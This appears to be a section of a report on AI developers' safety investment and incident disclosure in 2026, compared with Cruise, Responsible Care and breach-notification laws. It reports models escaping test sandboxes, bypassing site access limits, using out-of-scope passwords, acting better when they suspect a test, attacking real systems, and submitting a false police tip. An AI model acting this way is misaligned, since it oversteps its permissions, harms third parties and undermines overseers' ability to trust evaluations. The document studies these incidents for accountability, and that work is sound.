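### Anthropic's changes in 2026

OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 led its rival Anthropic to look for the same problem. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found the three incidents it disclosed on 30 July. Anthropic later extended the search to about 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Wang and colleagues similarly heard that other companies' failures are persuasive in arguments about budgets, though in this case the failure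 also led to a search.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published at the end of August, lists what the company did next. Anthropic stopped outside organisations from running cybersecurity tests on its unreleased models and briefly paused its own tests. It built a monitor that blocks a model's attempt to escape from a test, ends the task and alerts a person. It also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. Anthropic admitted that it had relied mostly on a single layer of defence, the set-up of the test environment.

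The same document describes bigger changes that Anthropic had made in the spring. In April it stopped all changes to its training tasks for about a month, and found problems in more than 10% of the tasks. Some could not be solved honestly, and others rewarded cheating. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features.

The July disclosures cannot have caused all of this work, because some of it began in April. Anthropic says it acted in the spring because its models had become powerful enough to attract skilled attackers, and because it was producing training tasks faster than it could check them. Fear of a future scandal may also have played a part.

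Anthropic tried to measure what its checks on training achieved by deliberately training one of its models on 80 tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, this model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other companies' systems. The same model before this training misbehaved less, as did several models that Anthropic sells. This is good evidence that flawed tasks can make a model dangerous, but weaker evidence that Anthropic has removed enough of them. The company suspects that flaws it missed contributed to the July incidents.

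A company can spend heavily on safety and still overlook the place where the next failure happens. In its spring effort, Anthropic had not given enough attention to tests run by outside partners, and the incidents it reported in July happened in one partner's test environment.

In October Anthropic disclosed more misbehaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website and getting around restrictions to reach data behind a fee or an access token. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considered these cases much less serious than those it reported in July. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company nevertheless cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations.

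Cutting off the internet almost certainly reduces the risk that a test harms a stranger, whatever the model tries to do. The drawback is that customers' agents use the live web, and Anthropic now has to study their behaviour on imitations of it. Outsiders also have to rely on the company's statement that the connection is off, and they may not know if the company restores it.

### A better score in a weakened sandbox

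Anthropic's models improved sharply on one test during 2026. The company deliberately weakens a model's sandbox, the closed environment it's supposed to work in, and checks whether the model will use passwords or files from outside it. Help Net Security (2026) reported that Claude Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios and Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, did so in 3.1%.

The newer model also flagged more often than other recent Claude models that it might be in a test. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version, this possibility came up in 96% of cases. If a model behaves better when it detects a possible test, its score will overstate its safety.

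An example with invented numbers shows how large this effect could be. Suppose a model suspects a test in 90% of scenarios and never breaks the rules in those. If it breaks them in 3.1% of all scenarios, it breaks them in 31% of the scenarios where it doesn't suspect one. That would be only a little better than Mythos 5's 39%.

The real improvement may be larger. Another recent model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 3.3% although it said less often than Mythos 5.2 that it suspected a test. If suspicion were the main cause of good behaviour, Opus 5.5 should have done noticeably worse. But a model can suspect a test without saying so, and the two models may differ in other ways.

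The institute also replayed its own incident from the summer, in which Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project. Newer Claude models attacked less but more often mentioned being tested, so this evidence from outside the company leaves the same doubt. When Anthropic edited the record of an incident to make it clearer that the situation was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm and attacked anyway, so belief in a simulation does not fully explain its behavior.

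Even if the improvement is entirely real, bad publicity may not have caused it. Customers don't want an agent that uses passwords without permission, so Anthropic had a commercial reason to fix this behaviour before anyone outside the company heard about it. The summer's disclosures probably made the work more urgent, but the scores alone can't show by how much.

### Calls to slow down

In September 2026 Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing for slower AI development. On 30 November OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on a limit to how far their systems may exceed human ability, and raise it only after showing that they have adequate safeguards (The Next Web reported this the same day). They suggested measuring ability by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

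Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December with the company's own perplexity figures and an offer to collaborate. Kaplan also argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate.

These statements are not yet commitments. They depend on an agreement among competitors that did not exist in early December, and neither company has to delay anything until there is one. Kaplan's figures are a small exception, because Anthropic released information that outsiders can use.

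A company can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to do so alone. Suppose a six-month delay would cost a developer $10 billion if its rivals carried on, but only $1 billion if they all delayed together. The developer values the extra safety from a joint delay at $3 billion, and a delay by one company would add almost no safety. This developer would gain $2 billion from a joint delay and lose about $10 billion by delaying alone, so it would offer to delay only if its rivals did too. A developer that wanted only good publicity would make the same offer, so we can't tell from the offer which kind of developer made it.

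A developer could show that it meant the offer by accepting a burden in advance, such as letting inspectors verify how much computing power it uses for training, or supporting a law that would bind it along with its rivals. Anthropic did say in its August document that any agreement should be lawful and verifiable, and it distinguished slowing the whole industry from putting safety before speed within one company. Its month-long freeze in April was an example of one company putting safety first. The freeze is better evidence of Anthropic's priorities than its calls for an agreement, because it interrupted work while rivals were free to continue.

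### What do developers spend on safety?

Public figures on safety budgets are scarce, and the available accounts of these failures don't include them. The NTSB lists Uber's reforms but not their cost, and Anthropic's August document contains no sums of money. People outside a company can't tell whether its safety budget rose after a failure without figures from before and after it.

In July 2023 OpenAI made an unusually specific promise to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team over four years. The team was to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI dissolved it in May 2024, and Fortune reported that the team had never received anything close to the promised share. Outsiders couldn't have checked whether the promise was kept, because OpenAI did not publish how it divided its computing power.

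Staff numbers give a rough idea of what Anthropic spent on the new work in the spring. If each of the 150 engineers cost the company $500,000 a year and worked on it for three months, the total would be about $19 million, or roughly 0.1% of the $17.0 billion that Anthropic earned in the third quarter of 2026. Pausing the features may have cost it more, but there is no public estimate of the lost sales.

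Even this estimate includes more than safety spending, because the engineers also worked on reliability, which customers pay for. Delaney and colleagues had the same problem with research papers, and wrote that there is no clear boundary between safety research and work on better products. A developer could therefore report a larger safety budget by changing what it counts.

Delaney and colleagues found no papers published by the three leading developers up to July 2024 on controlling a model that may not do what its developer intends. Anthropic's monitor for escape attempts is a control of this kind. But Anthropic was already monitoring its internal coding agents by April 2026, so the summer's failures seem to have led the company to extend this work rather than start it.

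Companies may not know these figures themselves. Wang and colleagues noted from their interviews that trade-offs are "never explicit numbers of value", but questions such as how long a team can work on something. Several participants wanted better ways to measure fairness, partly to persuade the people who set priorities. If managers can't measure what safety work achieves, a vivid story about another company's failure may influence them more than any estimate of risk.

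### What the chemical industry's programme achieved

Researchers have much better data on the chemical industry's response to Bhopal than on any AI company's reforms. King and Lenox used the emissions reports that American law requires from factories handling toxic chemicals. Their data covered 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996, and they weighted each chemical by its toxicity.

Members of the chemical industry's safety programme, Responsible Care, improved no faster than other firms. In some calculations they improved more slowly, but this difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms. Firms that polluted more than others in their line of business were also more likely to be members.

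The programme's design helps explain the result. It listed more than 100 management practices but required no specific cut in pollution. Each firm set its own targets and graded its own progress. One of the trade association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

Yet the toxicity-weighted emissions of the industry as a whole fell by nearly half. Lenox told the Duke Chronicle that the main reasons were public pressure and more efficient production. Public anger may therefore have reduced pollution even though the programme the industry created in response did not.

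The programme looks better if we judge it by accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001. They estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. A second method, which compared members' plants with similar non-member plants, gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

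Careful firms may be more likely to join a safety programme, which would make the programme look more effective than it is. To deal with this, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran used differences in how much pressure regulators put on firms over pollution, which made some firms more likely to join. The larger estimate depends on the assumption that this pressure did not affect accidents in any other way, which is hard to test. If the pressure also made managers more careful in general, the programme reduced accidents by less than the estimate suggests.

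The same two researchers found the opposite effect on pollution. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) reports that plants owned by members released about 16% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants owned by other firms. The two results are compatible, since members may have worked hardest to prevent the failures that would harm them most. An explosion can destroy a firm's own plant and make the news, while a slow release of chemicals does neither.

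AI developers could easily do the same, and fix agents that misuse passwords or chatbots that undress strangers before they deal with slower harms.

In 2005, Responsible Care made third-party certification compulsory. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) compared accidents at 1,136 plants before and after the change, from 1996 to 2010, and found no statistically significant effect. Because accidents are rare, the study could have missed a modest benefit, but it was less likely to miss a large one.

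King still considers outside checks important. He writes in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that the more successful programmes often use them, but that effective programmes also rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation to discipline members. The outside auditors that the White House accord requires may also need such pressure behind them. An auditor can confirm that a developer follows its own procedures without finding out whether those procedures make its models safer.

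## Does fear of bad publicity lead developers to hide failures?

Fear of bad publicity can make a company say less about a failure, and it seems to have done so at Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company. But in 2026 AI developers disclosed many of their own failures, including at least one that outsiders would probably never have noticed. Nobody can count the failures that companies have kept hidden, so these disclosures don't show that concealment is rare.

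### When hiding a failure pays

Customers and regulators can punish only the failures they find out about. In the safety-budget model, the expected loss is therefore the chance of a failure, times the chance that it becomes known, times the firm's own loss *L*. A firm can reduce its expected loss by failing less often or by hiding more of its failures.

A firm that keeps half of its failures quiet halves its expected loss. In the earlier example, halving the expected loss cut the best level of safety spending from about $14 million a year to zero, and secrecy would have the same effect.

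Hiding a failure is risky because people punish the cover-up as well as the failure. Suppose admitting a failure costs a firm $200 million and getting caught hiding it costs $1 billion. Hiding it then costs less on average only if the chance of getting caught is below 20%. A firm can also protect itself by not looking for failures in its own records, since nobody can accuse it of hiding something it never found.

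Brundage and colleagues (2020) wrote that a developer that reports an incident suffers the bad publicity alone, while everyone benefits from the lesson, so developers tend to report mainly good news. Avin, Belfield and colleagues (2021), in *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI*, added that a developer has even less reason to share its incidents if it can't trust its competitors to share theirs. If only one company in an industry reports its incidents honestly, it may look more dangerous than the others.

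Fear of criticism can also make a company hide its good work, as it did at the social media company that kept its responsible-AI efforts out of sight. Another of Wang and colleagues' interviewees said that press coverage makes lawsuits more likely, and that even a weak lawsuit can expose embarrassing information. The interviewee thought this risk helped the case for responsible AI. But the risk could also discourage employees from putting their worries in writing.

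### What Cruise told officials

*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs how Cruise responded after one of its cars ran over and dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. Remote assistants in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, while it was still dragging her. Yet Cruise at first classed the crash as minor, and its crisis team in San Francisco soon concentrated on the press, because the team thought early reports unfairly blamed the Cruise car instead of the human driver who had hit her first.

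A message in the crisis team's chat at 3:45 the next morning made clear that the car had moved with the woman underneath it. More than 100 employees knew this before Cruise met officials later that day. The table shows what Cruise told each audience.

| Audience | First account | Later account |
|---|---|---|
| Journalists | A video that ended at the moment of impact | Cruise did not correct its first statement when it learned of the dragging |
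| San Francisco's transport, police and fire officials | The full video, with a discussion of the dragging | None needed |
| NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator | A spoken summary that left out the dragging, and a video that failed to play that part | Full video the same day, but no written description until early November |
| California DMV | A meeting in which, the DMV says, Cruise did not disclose the dragging | Full video in mid-October |
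| California Public Utilities Commission | A phone call in which Cruise said the car stopped immediately on impact | Full video on 19 October |

The company showed the dragging to the police and sent the video to a federal regulator, so this doesn't look like a carefully planned cover-up.

Cruise's written reports are harder to excuse. NHTSA's *Consent Order* explains that companies had to describe what happened before, during and after a crash, within one day of learning about it and again on the tenth day. Cruise left the dragging out of both reports. Its lawyers said that a paralegal had written the first one with little oversight, but Koopman notes that the deputy general counsel and the communications director had approved a draft that omitted the dragging. The communications director's approval suggests that Cruise was thinking about publicity when it wrote the report.

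On 24 October, the day the DMV suspended its permits, Cruise wrote on its blog that it had "proactively shared information" with its regulators. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023) called this misleading because Cruise had withheld the full story from the commission for 15 days.

### Did Cruise intend to mislead them?

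Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate and published the firm's findings in January 2024. The firm interviewed 88 employees and contractors. According to the lawyers, managers had planned to play the full video and let it "speak for itself", expecting officials to ask questions. Poor internet connections probably disrupted the video in three meetings, and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. The lawyers blamed poor leadership, an "us versus them" attitude to regulators and a fixation on correcting the press. They found that the evidence so far did not establish intent to mislead.

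This finding warrants caution. Smith (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients included Cruise and General Motors, and that its report does not cover General Motors' internal discussions. Koopman recommends assuming that the report gives the most favourable picture possible.

In November 2024 Cruise admitted giving NHTSA a false record with the intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. This account is harsher than the lawyers' finding but doesn't flatly contradict it, because the charge concerned the written report and the finding rested largely on the meetings. Cruise also had a reason to accept the charge even if it disagreed, since prosecutors agreed not to pursue the case if the company met their conditions for three years.

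### The price of the omission

Cruise's fines were small, totaling about $2.1 million, or roughly what General Motors lost on Cruise every seven hours in 2023. Cruise paid the utilities commission $112,500, the maximum of $7,500 for each of the 15 days, according to Claims Journal (2024). It also paid NHTSA $1.5 million and a criminal fine of $500,000. It paid the injured woman $8 million, SFist (2024) reported.

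Losing its permits hurt Cruise much more than the fines did. Koopman argues that the main reason Cruise had to shut down was its failure to disclose that its car had dragged a pedestrian, not the crash itself. That is plausible, but the DMV also had safety concerns and might have suspended the permits even if Cruise had disclosed everything the morning after the crash.

If Cruise hoped to keep the dragging secret, it had little chance of succeeding, because the city's police and firefighters had been at the scene and had seen the full video. The DMV says it learned of the dragging from another government agency. A company whose AI agent misbehaves on someone else's server at night has a much better chance of keeping the incident secret.

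NHTSA's order also made it harder for Cruise to withhold information in future. For at least two years, the company had to report every 90 days on its mileage, software updates and known traffic violations. Cruise also reviewed its earlier crash reports and added missing details to four of them.

### The false murder tip

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was trying out tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model not to submit anything destructive but had not forbidden it to submit forms. In the tip, the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone near the scene who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

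Anthropic told Philadelphia police on 7 October that its AI model had sent them a fake murder tip, and published its report two days later. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) says that officials criticised the company for taking two months to report the incident. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic only found the tip in its logs on 28 September. If that is right, Anthropic took 72 days to notice the tip and nine more to tell the police, so most of the delay came from a failure of monitoring rather than from concealment.

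The police probably wouldn't have found out about the false tip if Anthropic hadn't reported it. They told reporters that the website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to them, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). A company that cared only about its image could have said nothing, with almost no risk. Anthropic reported the tip and was criticized worldwide for not doing so sooner, which may make other developers less willing to report their own failures.

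Anthropic's report left out the names of the organisations involved and limited the detail about each case. Anthropic said it did this to avoid exposing weaknesses in the organisations' systems, and because they had asked it to. These are good reasons for withholding names, but the omissions make it harder for outsiders to check Anthropic's judgement that the effects were minimal. Anthropic did notify every government agency involved and brief the White House.

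### What outside reviewers saw

In October 2026, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developer's intentions. METR tentatively agreed, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But it also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and these led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

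In November METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that publishing it could help other developers move faster. That reason is plausible, and the evidence concerned the company's progress rather than a failure. But readers can't tell whether a redaction protects a secret or avoids embarrassment. A reviewer who has read the full text can at least warn the public when the missing parts are worse than the published ones, as METR did in October.

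### Why did developers disclose so much?

Several developers volunteered bad news in the summer and autumn of 2026. After the disclosures in July and August, OpenAI described six more cases of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour in September, and Anthropic published more reports in September and October.

Some of these failures would have been hard to hide. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, which could have revealed the attack if OpenAI had not. Once OpenAI had disclosed its failure, other developers also risked less by disclosing theirs. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported Anthropic's disclosure alongside OpenAI's and presented the failures as a problem that leading developers shared. Avin and colleagues feared the reverse, that each company would stay silent because it expected the others to.

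A company that discloses a failure also gets to explain it first. Anthropic said that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, so The Next Web told readers that the cause was not a model deciding to break out. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, and hiding a serious incident from investors could have exposed it to lawsuits.

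Developers may also disclose failures because they sincerely want to be open. But a developer that disclosed a failure because the victim already knew about it, or because it was preparing a share sale, may say less about a failure that nobody else has seen.

### How reporting rules change the calculation

A rule can make silence more expensive, or it can make honesty cheaper. The table compares four approaches.

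| Approach | Deadline | Effect on the incentive to hide | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal crash reports for automated cars, as they stood in 2023 | One day after the company learns of the crash, with an update on the tenth day | Makes exposure more likely and adds fines for omissions | The company writes the description |
| California's 2025 law on advanced AI | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Informs officials but keeps the reports out of public records | Most incidents without injuries or a catastrophic risk |
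| EU AI Act, for the most capable models | "Without undue delay" | Informs officials, who can fine the developer | Incidents below the threshold of serious harm |
| Confidential reporting by American pilots | Ten days, to qualify for protection from penalties | Makes honesty cheaper | Accidents and crimes |

The false murder tip would probably not have met either AI law's definition of a reportable incident, since it injured nobody and did no serious damage. Even if California's law had covered it, the 15-day reporting period would have started when Anthropic discovered the tip, so its nine-day delay would have met the deadline. Reporting deadlines do little about failures that a developer never looks for. Requiring developers to search their records, or giving an auditor access to them, would address that problem more directly.

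California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation. That fine alone would hardly deter a developer from hiding an incident if it expected the publicity to cost it $200 million. But a law also gives employees who want to report an incident a strong argument to use with their managers.

American pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report this way. Brundage et al. and Avin et al. proposed a similar system for AI, in which a trusted third party would collect incident reports and hide the developer's identity.

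In the safety-budget model, a developer that can report a failure confidentially loses less from it, and so has less reason to prevent the next one. In return, every developer learns more about what can go wrong. At Knight Capital, where managers overlooked a cheap precaution, such information might have helped more than a larger penalty. But anonymous reports may be less persuasive than public ones, since managers probably worry more about a failure at a named competitor than about one at an unnamed firm.

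### Does compulsory disclosure make companies safer?

Laws on stolen data offer a partial test. In 2003, American states began requiring firms to tell people when someone had stolen their personal information. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) used the different dates of these laws to estimate their effect, and found that they reduced identity theft from data breaches by about 6% on average.

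This is a modest benefit, and it may not have come from higher security spending. People who learn that a thief has their card number can cancel the card, which reduces identity theft even if the firm changes nothing. Firms may also have collected less data, which would make a breach less harmful without any spending on security.

Pollution reports are another example. A 1986 law, passed after the Bhopal disaster, made American factories disclose the emissions figures that King and Lenox used. The reports gave the public something specific to be angry about, which may have helped reduce the chemical industry's emissions. But there are no equivalent figures for factories that didn't have to report, so it is hard to say how much of the reduction was due to disclosure.
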